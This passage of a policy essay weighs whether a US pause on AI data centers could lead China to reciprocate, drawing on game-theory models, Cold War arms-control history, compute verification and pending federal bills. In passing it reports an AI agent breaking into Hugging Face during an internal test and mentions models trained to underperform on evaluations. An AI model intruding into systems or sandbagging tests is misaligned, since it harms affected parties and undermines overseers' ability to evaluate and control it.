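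Companies in the model can also return to full speed at once, while a country that had stopped building data centers would need a year or two to do so.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that each make a single choice between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower but safe. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it receives 1 and the other state receives 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control, each state loses *C*.

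Whether the follower answers a pause with a pause depends on this condition:

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *P* − 1

*P* is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a paused rival. *B* is larger when states are more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table applies the paper's formulas to its winner-takes-all case (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (*B* = 1.5). The entries are values of *C*, and a value of 1 is as bad as a safe win is good.

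| | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

A big lead makes the leader more willing to pause but makes the follower harder to persuade. A state matches an equal rival's pause once *C* reaches 1.6. A follower with only a 12% chance of winning does not match the leader's pause until *C* reaches 3.6, because that pause gives it an opportunity it would not otherwise have. China is more like this follower than an equal rival, since it trails in both compute and models. If losing safely were less bad (*W* = 0.7), the follower's threshold would fall to about 2.2, so a promise to share the benefits of AI could help persuade it to pause.

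"Pause" here seems to mean something milder than a complete halt, because in the unequal case a leader that pauses while the follower races still wins 62% of the time. A leader that stopped completely would have more to lose, so it would have to fear losing control more before it chose to stop. The states also choose only once, so neither can watch the other and respond.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a mutual moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American concern has lasted, and an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also found that 64% think AI is developing too fast. But this evidence comes mostly from Western researchers,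 voters and governments, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders are near the point where they would reciprocate.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He said the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. The country gave up little, because it could rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence, and it had more to fear if cheap germ weapons spread. In 1972, the Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons.

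The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the deaths. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their own program.

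This is the worst case for unilateral restraint, since the rival promised to follow and then sped up. The treaty had no inspections, and a germ weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory. Large data centers are far easier to identify. A 170 MW campus is hard to disguise, and outside researchers can already estimate the power and chips at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But they can't see which model the chips are training, so a rival could honor a limit on construction while using its existing chips for whatever the limit was meant to prevent.

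Nixon also gave up a weapon his generals could do without. A government that limited AI data centers would give up commercial and military benefits it values, so the sacrifice would be more convincing but harder to sustain.

### The nuclear test moratorium and Osgood's small steps

On March 31, 1958, shortly after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow. Both went ahead with their planned tests. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by October 31, and it set off two more bombs in early November before it stopped.

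None of the three countries tested again for almost three years. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

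The Soviet Union's unconditional halt to nuclear testing did not lead to a matching one, but Eisenhower's offer, which set a date and a condition, did. The moratorium lasted partly because other countries could detect a large explosion from a distance. They could not easily detect preparations, so the Soviet Union was able to get a long series of tests ready before it resumed. Breaking a freeze on data centers would give rivals much more warning because large campuses take so long to build, but a country could break a freeze on training within days by using existing buildings.

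In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to begin mutual restraint without a treaty. One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to respond however it chooses. The concession must be easy to check and must not weaken the country's ability to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first country pushes back just hard enough to restore the earlier balance, then tries again.

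In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline ten days later, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. Admirers of Osgood's method often cite these events. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and their diplomats had been discussing a test ban for years, so it is hard to say how much Kennedy's announcement contributed. Both countries also kept testing underground.

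A data center measure that followed Osgood's pattern might halt approvals for the very largest campuses for six months and publicly invite China to do the same. Outsiders could verify the state pauses of 2026, but no governor invited China to match one. The freeze proposed in Congress is far larger than any first step Osgood would have taken.

### Offers and replies in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking unilaterally was the first.

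Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon said that his company would accept such evaluators too, and by November the White House had called for similar steps across the industry. This resembles Osgood's method, because a rival matched a small concession that outsiders could check. Evaluators could also make it easier to slow down later. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle region, pacing can break down if companies keep their strongest models hidden for too long, because a cheater can build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

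Nobody in the industry made an equally unconditional commitment to slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay in three words, but then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also proposed talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

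Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that this call to slow down comes from the company now in the lead. A follower has reason to distrust such a call even if the leader is sincere, because stopping would keep the leader ahead.

The reaction in China was hostile. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI, and the foreign ministry urged everyone to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. Amodei had asked OpenAI to accept the same burden as Anthropic, but he asked China to cooperate while the United States kept advanced chips from it. An agreement on those terms could have fixed China in second place. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*,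 adds that calling China a "grave danger" left little room for negotiation, even if Amodei's assessment is right. Falcucci would start from what both countries stand to lose.

The American government rejected a slowdown too. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled AI talks for November.

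Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

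Neither president offered to slow down. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts expect Beijing to answer further American restrictions in kind. Such retaliation is different from the mutual restraint sought by people who want both countries to slow down.

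These meetings show that Chinese leaders are willing to discuss accidents and human control, but they don't show how China would respond to an American slowdown, because the United States has not tried one.

### A sign of sincerity or a wasted bargaining chip

A government gives stronger evidence of its intentions by slowing its own industry than by making a speech. A nationwide freeze would put hundreds of billions of dollars of construction at risk, which a government would be unlikely to do as a bluff. A US freeze would therefore give Beijing a reason to believe that Washington feared AI more than it feared China.

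A US pause on data centers can prompt Chinese restraint only if Beijing sees it as part of an offer to limit AI development on both sides. The governors who paused data centers gave local reasons, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude only that American voters dislike data centers. Tighter chip controls during a freeze would make such an offer even harder to recognize.

Opponents of unilateral steps reply that a country should not limit itself without getting concessions in return. If the United States stops building for its own reasons, China benefits without promising anything. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. josefely also thinks a unilateral slowdown does not work.

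Game theory supports part of this reply. Fudenberg and Koh show that two rivals can keep to a slower pace because each knows the other would race after any violation. The longer a country needs to restart construction, the weaker that threat becomes. Chip controls could replace some of the lost pressure, since Washington can tighten them quickly.

But a freeze can be conditional. Eisenhower's suspension was initially for one year, and Kennedy's promise depended on what others did. A short halt with a public expiry date would show some willingness to make sacrifices, and Congress could make its renewal depend on China's response. The bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez contains only a weak version of this idea. Its export ban gives other countries a reason to pass comparable laws, but the freeze at home would continue even if China stopped building.

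### What inspectors could check

For a mutual slowdown, each country would need a way to check on the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024) review the options in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that a determined government might try to cheat.

Inspectors could start with existing technology by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can increasingly train one model across many smaller sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even modest data centers. Chips could eventually report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but they would need much better protection against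 tampering.

Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data center that both governments trust, but the governments would first have to build that data center. A simpler method limits how much data can pass between small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still be used to answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart thought this needed only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

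A mutual limit on construction is one of the easier AI agreements to verify, since inspectors could check it without learning what any company was training. The main gap would be replacement chips in existing buildings. Satellites can't detect them, so inspectors would still have to go inside or track deliveries.

### The time left to answer cheating

Even good inspectors are useful only if their government can act on what they find. Gan examines this problem for an agreement in which both countries stop improving AI but continue safety research. As in the simulation of a leader that pauses alone, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, the leader has twelve months to find out and respond.

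The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks even if both countries obey at first. Their models stay the same, but their compute keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later can do its research faster. After both countries had complied for 24 months, a follower that started cheating would need only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the visible lead would be as large as on the first day.

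In the example, each country values the outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both comply
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its average payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 (both race) + 0.68 × 3.2 (cheating succeeds), or about 2.5, the same as for complying. If inspectors detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of *m* per month and the other country needs to find out within *w* months to respond in time, the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Reaching 32% requires *m* = 0.383 / *w*, so halving *w* doubles the detection rate needed.

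Monitoring at level *m* costs each country 27*m*. Each gains 1.5 by complying instead of racing, so neither will pay for a level above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that level, deterrence works only if a country has at least 6.89 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the countries would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring to make deterrence work.

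| Months into the pause | Months to answer cheating | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 (less than racing) |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast, and the date changes a lot with these values. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and if the cost doubles, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the date falls to month 10.9. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, the date moves to month 25.5, because compliance becomes safer and so more valuable. At the baseline monitoring cost, two countries with equal compute would have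 too little time from the start, even if one were six months behind.

Two of the example's assumptions deserve more doubt than its numbers. The first is that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss. In the underlying simulation, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after its scheduled restart. The second is that the leader's threat to restart is believable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the much higher ones from the simulation, a race is so dangerous that for the first six months the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart and join the race. The same danger that gives countries a reason to sign an agreement can therefore also make them reluctant to enforce it.

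Limits on data centers could help keep the response time from shrinking. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would not fall during the pause if both countries also stopped adding compute, including new chips in existing data centers.

An American limit would also give China more time to respond to American cheating. The main example fixes that time at twelve months. In a variant, the time shrinks as American compute grows, and a secret American advance becomes decisive after twelve months' worth of full-speed progress. China then runs short of time first, and the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. If American compute stopped growing at the start of the pause, the date would return to month 18.9 under the same equations, even if Chinese compute kept growing.

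## Criteria for judging an imperfect measure

People argue about freezing American data centers alone largely because countries have no agreement to slow AI together and allow inspections. Without one, governments have to choose among incomplete measures. Two ideas from economics can help them choose: Harold Demsetz's warning against judging real policies against an ideal, which mostly helps supporters of restrictions, and the theory of the second best, which mostly helps critics.

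### Real options and partial fixes

In 1969 the American economist Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana approach" to policy, in which people reject an existing arrangement because it falls short of an ideal. He thought they should compare it with other arrangements that could actually exist, faults included.

Critics are right that a moratorium leaves China free to build, lets some projects move elsewhere, and does nothing about chips already running. But these shortcomings show only that a moratorium is worse than a worldwide agreement. Supporters can fairly reply that it should be compared with what will happen without one.

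Demsetz's warning also applies to supporters of limits. He mainly objected to economists who compared real markets with an ideal government. Supporters make the same mistake if they assume that researchers will spend every month of a pause on safety, and that Congress will then write good rules and lift the pause on time.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of the second best in a 1956 paper. The best outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. They showed that if one condition can't be met, meeting the others is no longer generally the best policy, and getting closer to meeting them can make matters worse. Suppose a factory is both a monopoly and a polluter. It charges more and sells less than competing firms would. Breaking up the monopoly lowers prices, so the new firms produce and pollute more. If the government can't limit the pollution, the public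 may end up worse off.

A safe slowdown may likewise require that the leader slows down and that its rivals don't take over the dangerous work. In Gan's simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk made a leader with no rival safer but raised the total risk when a rival kept racing. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint in AI development but says it could do net harm by giving ground to authoritarian governments, concentrating power in whoever enforces it, or building up an overhang.

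According to the theory, general principles can't settle whether a particular partial fix will help, but this doesn't mean that partial fixes usually fail. For the same reason, fewer restrictions aren't necessarily better. Developers already build with sales tax exemptions and pay nothing for the risks that their customers' AI may impose on other people, so removing one more restriction could also make matters worse.

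### Nine criteria

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Goal served | What do the sponsors want, and would the measure deliver it if it worked as planned? |
| Delay net of displacement | How much later does advanced AI arrive worldwide, after blocked projects have moved? |
| Lead lost | By how many months does the country's lead shrink? |
| Use made of the time | What will people do during the delay that they would not have done otherwise? |
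| Economic cost | What do companies, workers and customers give up? |
| Reversibility | How quickly can a government end the measure, and how long does recovery take? |
| Effect on the rival | Does the rival slow down, carry on or speed up? |
| Effect on later policy | Does the measure make better rules easier or harder to adopt? |
| Realistic alternative | What would happen without it, given existing laws and the votes available? |

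Some of these criteria overlap. For example, a data center that moves to a rival country both reduces the delay and shrinks the lead, so a comparison has to avoid counting the same harm twice.

How much of the lead a country loses depends on the kind of slowdown as well as its length. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag of about seven months would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that limiting American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for safety tests might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

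Delay alone does not make AI safer, so it matters how the time is used. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer that is ahead slows down and spends the extra time on safety. Anthropic is now doing this on a small scale. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This delay has a stated purpose and a date for checking the results, but most data center moratoriums have neither for AI safety.

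A measure can also change what a rival expects. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival is going slowly, it adds 40 percentage points of risk, which a country would accept only if it valued winning very highly. A measure that persuades the rival to go slowly may therefore be worth much more than the months it gains directly.

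The AI Futures Project thinks slowing AI early would set a precedent for later policy and give officials practice before the most dangerous period. Carlsmith worries that a badly designed attempt could cause a backlash and make the issue more partisan without making anyone safer. Both effects are hard to predict, so neither should be the sole reason to adopt or reject a weak measure.

The realistic alternative to a moratorium at the end of 2026 is a set of mostly voluntary checks. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors. In June it also made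 Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A moratorium would therefore add to some existing oversight, much of which depends on the companies' cooperation and the president's priorities.

### A break-even rule

Some of these criteria can be combined in a simple test. A measure pays when

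*r* × *m* > *L* + *C*

Here *r* is the reduction in the risk of catastrophe for each month gained, *m* is the number of months gained after accounting for displacement, *L* is the added risk from a smaller lead, and *C* is all other costs. Everything except *m* is measured in percentage points of risk.

Converting economic costs to those units requires deciding how much money a lower risk is worth. If a government would spend $100 billion to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one point, a measure that costs the economy $40 billion has a *C* of 0.4. Many people will dislike this conversion, but anyone who rejects a safety measure as too expensive has already made one implicitly.

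The table applies the rule to two hypothetical national pauses. Both delay American AI by five months but shorten the American lead by only three, because the rival has less to copy and slows down too.

| | Well-used pause | Wasted pause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before displacement | 5 months | 5 months |
| Share of the delay that displacement cancels | 20% | 40% |
| Net months gained (*m*) | 4 | 3 |
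| Risk reduced per month (*r*) | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| **Total benefit (*r* × *m*)** | **2.0 points** | **0.3 points** |
| Lead lost | 3 months | 3 months |
| Added risk per month of lead lost | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Added risk from the smaller lead (*L*) | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Other costs (*C*) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| **Total cost (*L* + *C*)** | **1.0 point** | **1.4 points** |
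| **Result** | **Pays by 1.0 point** | **Fails by 1.1 points** |

Changing *r*, the risk reduced per month, is enough to reverse the result for either pause. If only *r* fell to 0.1, the benefit of the well-used pause would drop to 0.4 points and the pause would no longer be worthwhile. If it instead kept its *r* but had the wasted pause's higher displacement, greater harm from lost lead and greater other harms, its benefit would be 1.5 points and its total harm 1.4, so it would still be barely worthwhile. Raising *r* to 0.5 is the only single change from the table that would make the wasted pause worthwhile.

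The fivefold difference in *r* is hypothetical but not unreasonably large. In Gan's simulation, a twelve-month pause spent on safety research reduced risk more than five times as much as one spent serving customers. A pause on construction lets companies choose between these uses unless another rule requires one of them.

The well-used pause also does more harm than good if each lost month of lead adds more than about 0.53 points of risk, rather than the assumed 0.2. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world could reasonably choose a number that high.

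Neither value is likely to stay constant. The AI Futures Project thinks a month gained late in AI's development is worth more than one gained early. In its illustrative figures, good regulation reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If that reduction took the extra year the group thinks the United States has, *r* would be almost three percentage points a month. Some of the reduction would come from safer designs rather than extra time, and losing a month of lead would also do more harm at that stage. Even so, a slowdown that fails the test in 2027 might pass it in 2029.

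The rule also helps expose inconsistent arguments. A pause too small to delay AI much usually can't reduce the lead much either, since both effects come from the same missing compute. A critic who says a pause would barely delay AI but would greatly reduce the lead has to explain why the two effects differ. The most plausible explanation is that the blocked capacity moves to a rival or its suppliers, which reduces the lead without slowing AI worldwide.

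### Federal bills that regulate models directly

Several members of Congress propose to regulate AI models instead of the buildings that house them. The most ambitious proposal for controlling the speed of development is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum standard that states could exceed, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

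A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the three main federal proposals. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

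The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute, and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read the draft as letting CAISI, in effect, forbid AI research done entirely by AI.

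A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because inspectors can count the chips assigned to a training run, while no single test measures how capable a model is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to an earlier federal framework partly because there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) or loss of control. It also objected to having CAISI develop those methods later with the companies being measured. The same objection applies to a limit on capability growth. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined index of many tests, including private ones that companies can't prepare for, and looking for signs that a developer has trained its models to underperform.

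Timing is an even bigger weakness. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, in the second half of 2028 if Congress passed it early in 2027. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as the summer of 2027. If that happens, the limits on growth would arrive about a year late.

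Other federal bills would give the government narrower or blunter powers.

- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bipartisan version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in several areas, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Trahan's revised version keeps stronger state laws.
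- *The AI Kill Switch Act*, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.
- *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set up safeguards, according to Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*.

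The Kill Switch Act covers only AI systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, a gap that matters for any law based on commercial use. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill would not have covered it. The SAFE AI Act, which would require tests before internal use, would come closer to addressing the problem.

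Anthropic has been promoting a more limited bill. According to CNA, a judge could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei has since proposed going further, with companies waiting 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to develop its successor.

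None of these bills is close to becoming law. The incoming Democratic majority may find some Republican support, but AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry. Wiblin thinks California could act first. Its governor has proposed letting the state cap how much compute a company uses for AI research done by AI. Such a cap would be harder to avoid than New York's pause because a developer can't move all its researchers out of California in a few months. The rules could also partly cover companies that only do business in the state, though the courts might strike the rules down.

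### Four designs compared

| Criterion | New York's time-limited pause | Rules that make data centers pay grid costs | National freeze with an export ban | Limits on capability growth (draft SAFE AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal served | Local environment, grid and bills | Fair electricity bills | Slower AI, protection of workers, local control | Safer AI |
| Delay net of displacement | Close to zero | Close to zero; serious projects may even connect sooner | Potentially large and growing each year | Potentially large, but little in the first 18 months |
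| Lead lost | Close to zero | Close to zero | Potentially all of it after several years | Depends on the limits, which CAISI could adjust |
| Use made of the time | An environmental study | Not designed to gain time | Congress writes laws; companies have no new safety duties meanwhile | Evaluators test models and companies meet safety standards |
| Economic cost | Small and mostly local | Small; developers pay more and other customers less | Very high, including lost chip exports | Moderate to high, mainly for a few developers |
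| Reversibility | Easy | Fairly easy, though some contracts last for years | Needs a new law, then a year or two of construction | Officials could loosen limits quickly, but AI might then jump ahead |
| Effect on the rival | None | None | Fewer American chips, more reason to make its own | Fewer new American models to copy |
| Effect on later policy | Gives officials leverage over developers, but not over AI models | May satisfy voters without limiting AI | Could open negotiations or cause a backlash | Trains inspectors whom a later treaty could use |
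| Realistic alternative | Ordinary permits, case by case | Voluntary pledges and the federal law of December 3 | The voluntary accord, or a bill that regulates models | The voluntary accord and occasional government orders |

New York's pause does little for AI safety and has little downside, because developers can build in other states. Its value depends on whether the environmental study leads to better rules for data centers.

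Making data centers pay grid costs is the easiest of the four to defend on its own terms, though it isn't meant to slow AI. It keeps other electricity customers from paying those costs, regardless of what China does. It also attracts votes from both parties. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that combined ratepayer protections with changes to federal permitting, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

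The national freeze would delay AI far more than any state pause, and the export ban would stop much of the capacity from moving abroad. The freeze does poorly on *r* in the break-even rule because it would impose no new safety duties on AI companies. The rule also overrates a long freeze because it counts every month of lead equally. The last few months of a lead are probably worth more than the first few, so a measure that could use up the whole lead needs a larger benefit. A freeze that expired after six months and required safety work during that time would look considerably better.

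The limits in the SAFE AI Act have the best chance of a high *r*, because evaluators would work inside the companies while development slowed. CAISI could also adjust the limits if a rival got too close, whereas a rigid limit could repeat the failure of the risk ceiling in Gan's simulation. The act would not restrict construction, though, so an overhang could build up. It is also only a draft with one Republican sponsor, so it may never pass, and if it did, officials could use their powers badly or not at all.

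### Why the verdict depends on the goal

People can agree on every fact in the table and still rank the designs differently because they worry about different things. A household worried about its electricity bill should prefer the cost rules to the other three designs, however dangerous AI turns out to be. Someone mainly worried about losing control of AI should prefer the SAFE AI Act, even though it would do nothing about electricity bills.

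Goals can also conflict. Limits on developing new models would free up compute, and companies would probably use much of it to serve customers. The AI Futures Project would require each company to devote a minimum of perhaps 70% of its compute to outside customers. A policy that makes future models safer could therefore spread today's AI faster and cause some workers to be replaced sooner. Sanders's freeze would limit the compute available for both developing models and serving customers, so it is better suited to protecting jobs than judging it on safety alone would suggest.

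The SAFE AI Act is also too weak for people who think superintelligence should never exist. Casar responded to Amodei's latest proposals by arguing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). For him, a few extra months of preparation do little good if the same system is built anyway. A temporary measure would then be useful mainly if it made a permanent ban more likely.

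Local control is a separate goal. A town that wants the power to refuse a data center may gain a great deal from a moratorium but gains nothing from the SAFE AI Act. The break-even rule is the wrong test for this goal because it measures only the risk of catastrophe and the costs of reducing it.

### Whether such criteria can justify anything

With nine criteria and several unknown numbers, an advocate can probably find a combination that favors almost any measure. This is a serious objection, especially for *r*, which nobody has measured. Someone who assumes that each month of delay removes five points of risk will approve nearly every slowdown, while someone who assumes it removes none will never approve one on safety grounds.

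Some conclusions don't depend on the disputed numbers, though. If every project that New York blocks moves to another state and opens on time, the net delay is zero, so there is no safety benefit from delay, however dangerous AI is estimated to be. Likewise, even a very high value for *r* doesn't justify a design if another would gain the same number of months with less waste.

Both sides can also work backward from the break-even point. The wasted pause would need an *r* of about 0.47 points a month to break even, nearly five times the assumed value. Its supporters would have to name the research, tests or security work that could achieve this, and say who would pay for it. Opponents who think the pause would give up too much of the lead can do the same calculation for *L* and explain how the rival would get the chips it needs to catch up. These explanations are easier to check than a bare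 estimate of risk.

It helps to choose which numbers to track before comparing designs, and to set a date for checking them. After a year, New York could count how many blocked projects had moved and how many had been abandoned, and assess what officials had learned from the study. Supporters should also say in advance what would change their minds. Carlsmith, who favors trying hard to gain the ability to slow AI, accepts that new evidence could count against the options actually available even while serious risk remains.

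Comparison with the realistic alternative is the easiest criterion to abuse. Supporters of a freeze may compare it with no oversight, even though the voluntary accord already exists, while critics may compare it with a well-run version of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Anyone who rejects the freeze because Congress could pass something better has to allow for the chance that Congress passes neither.
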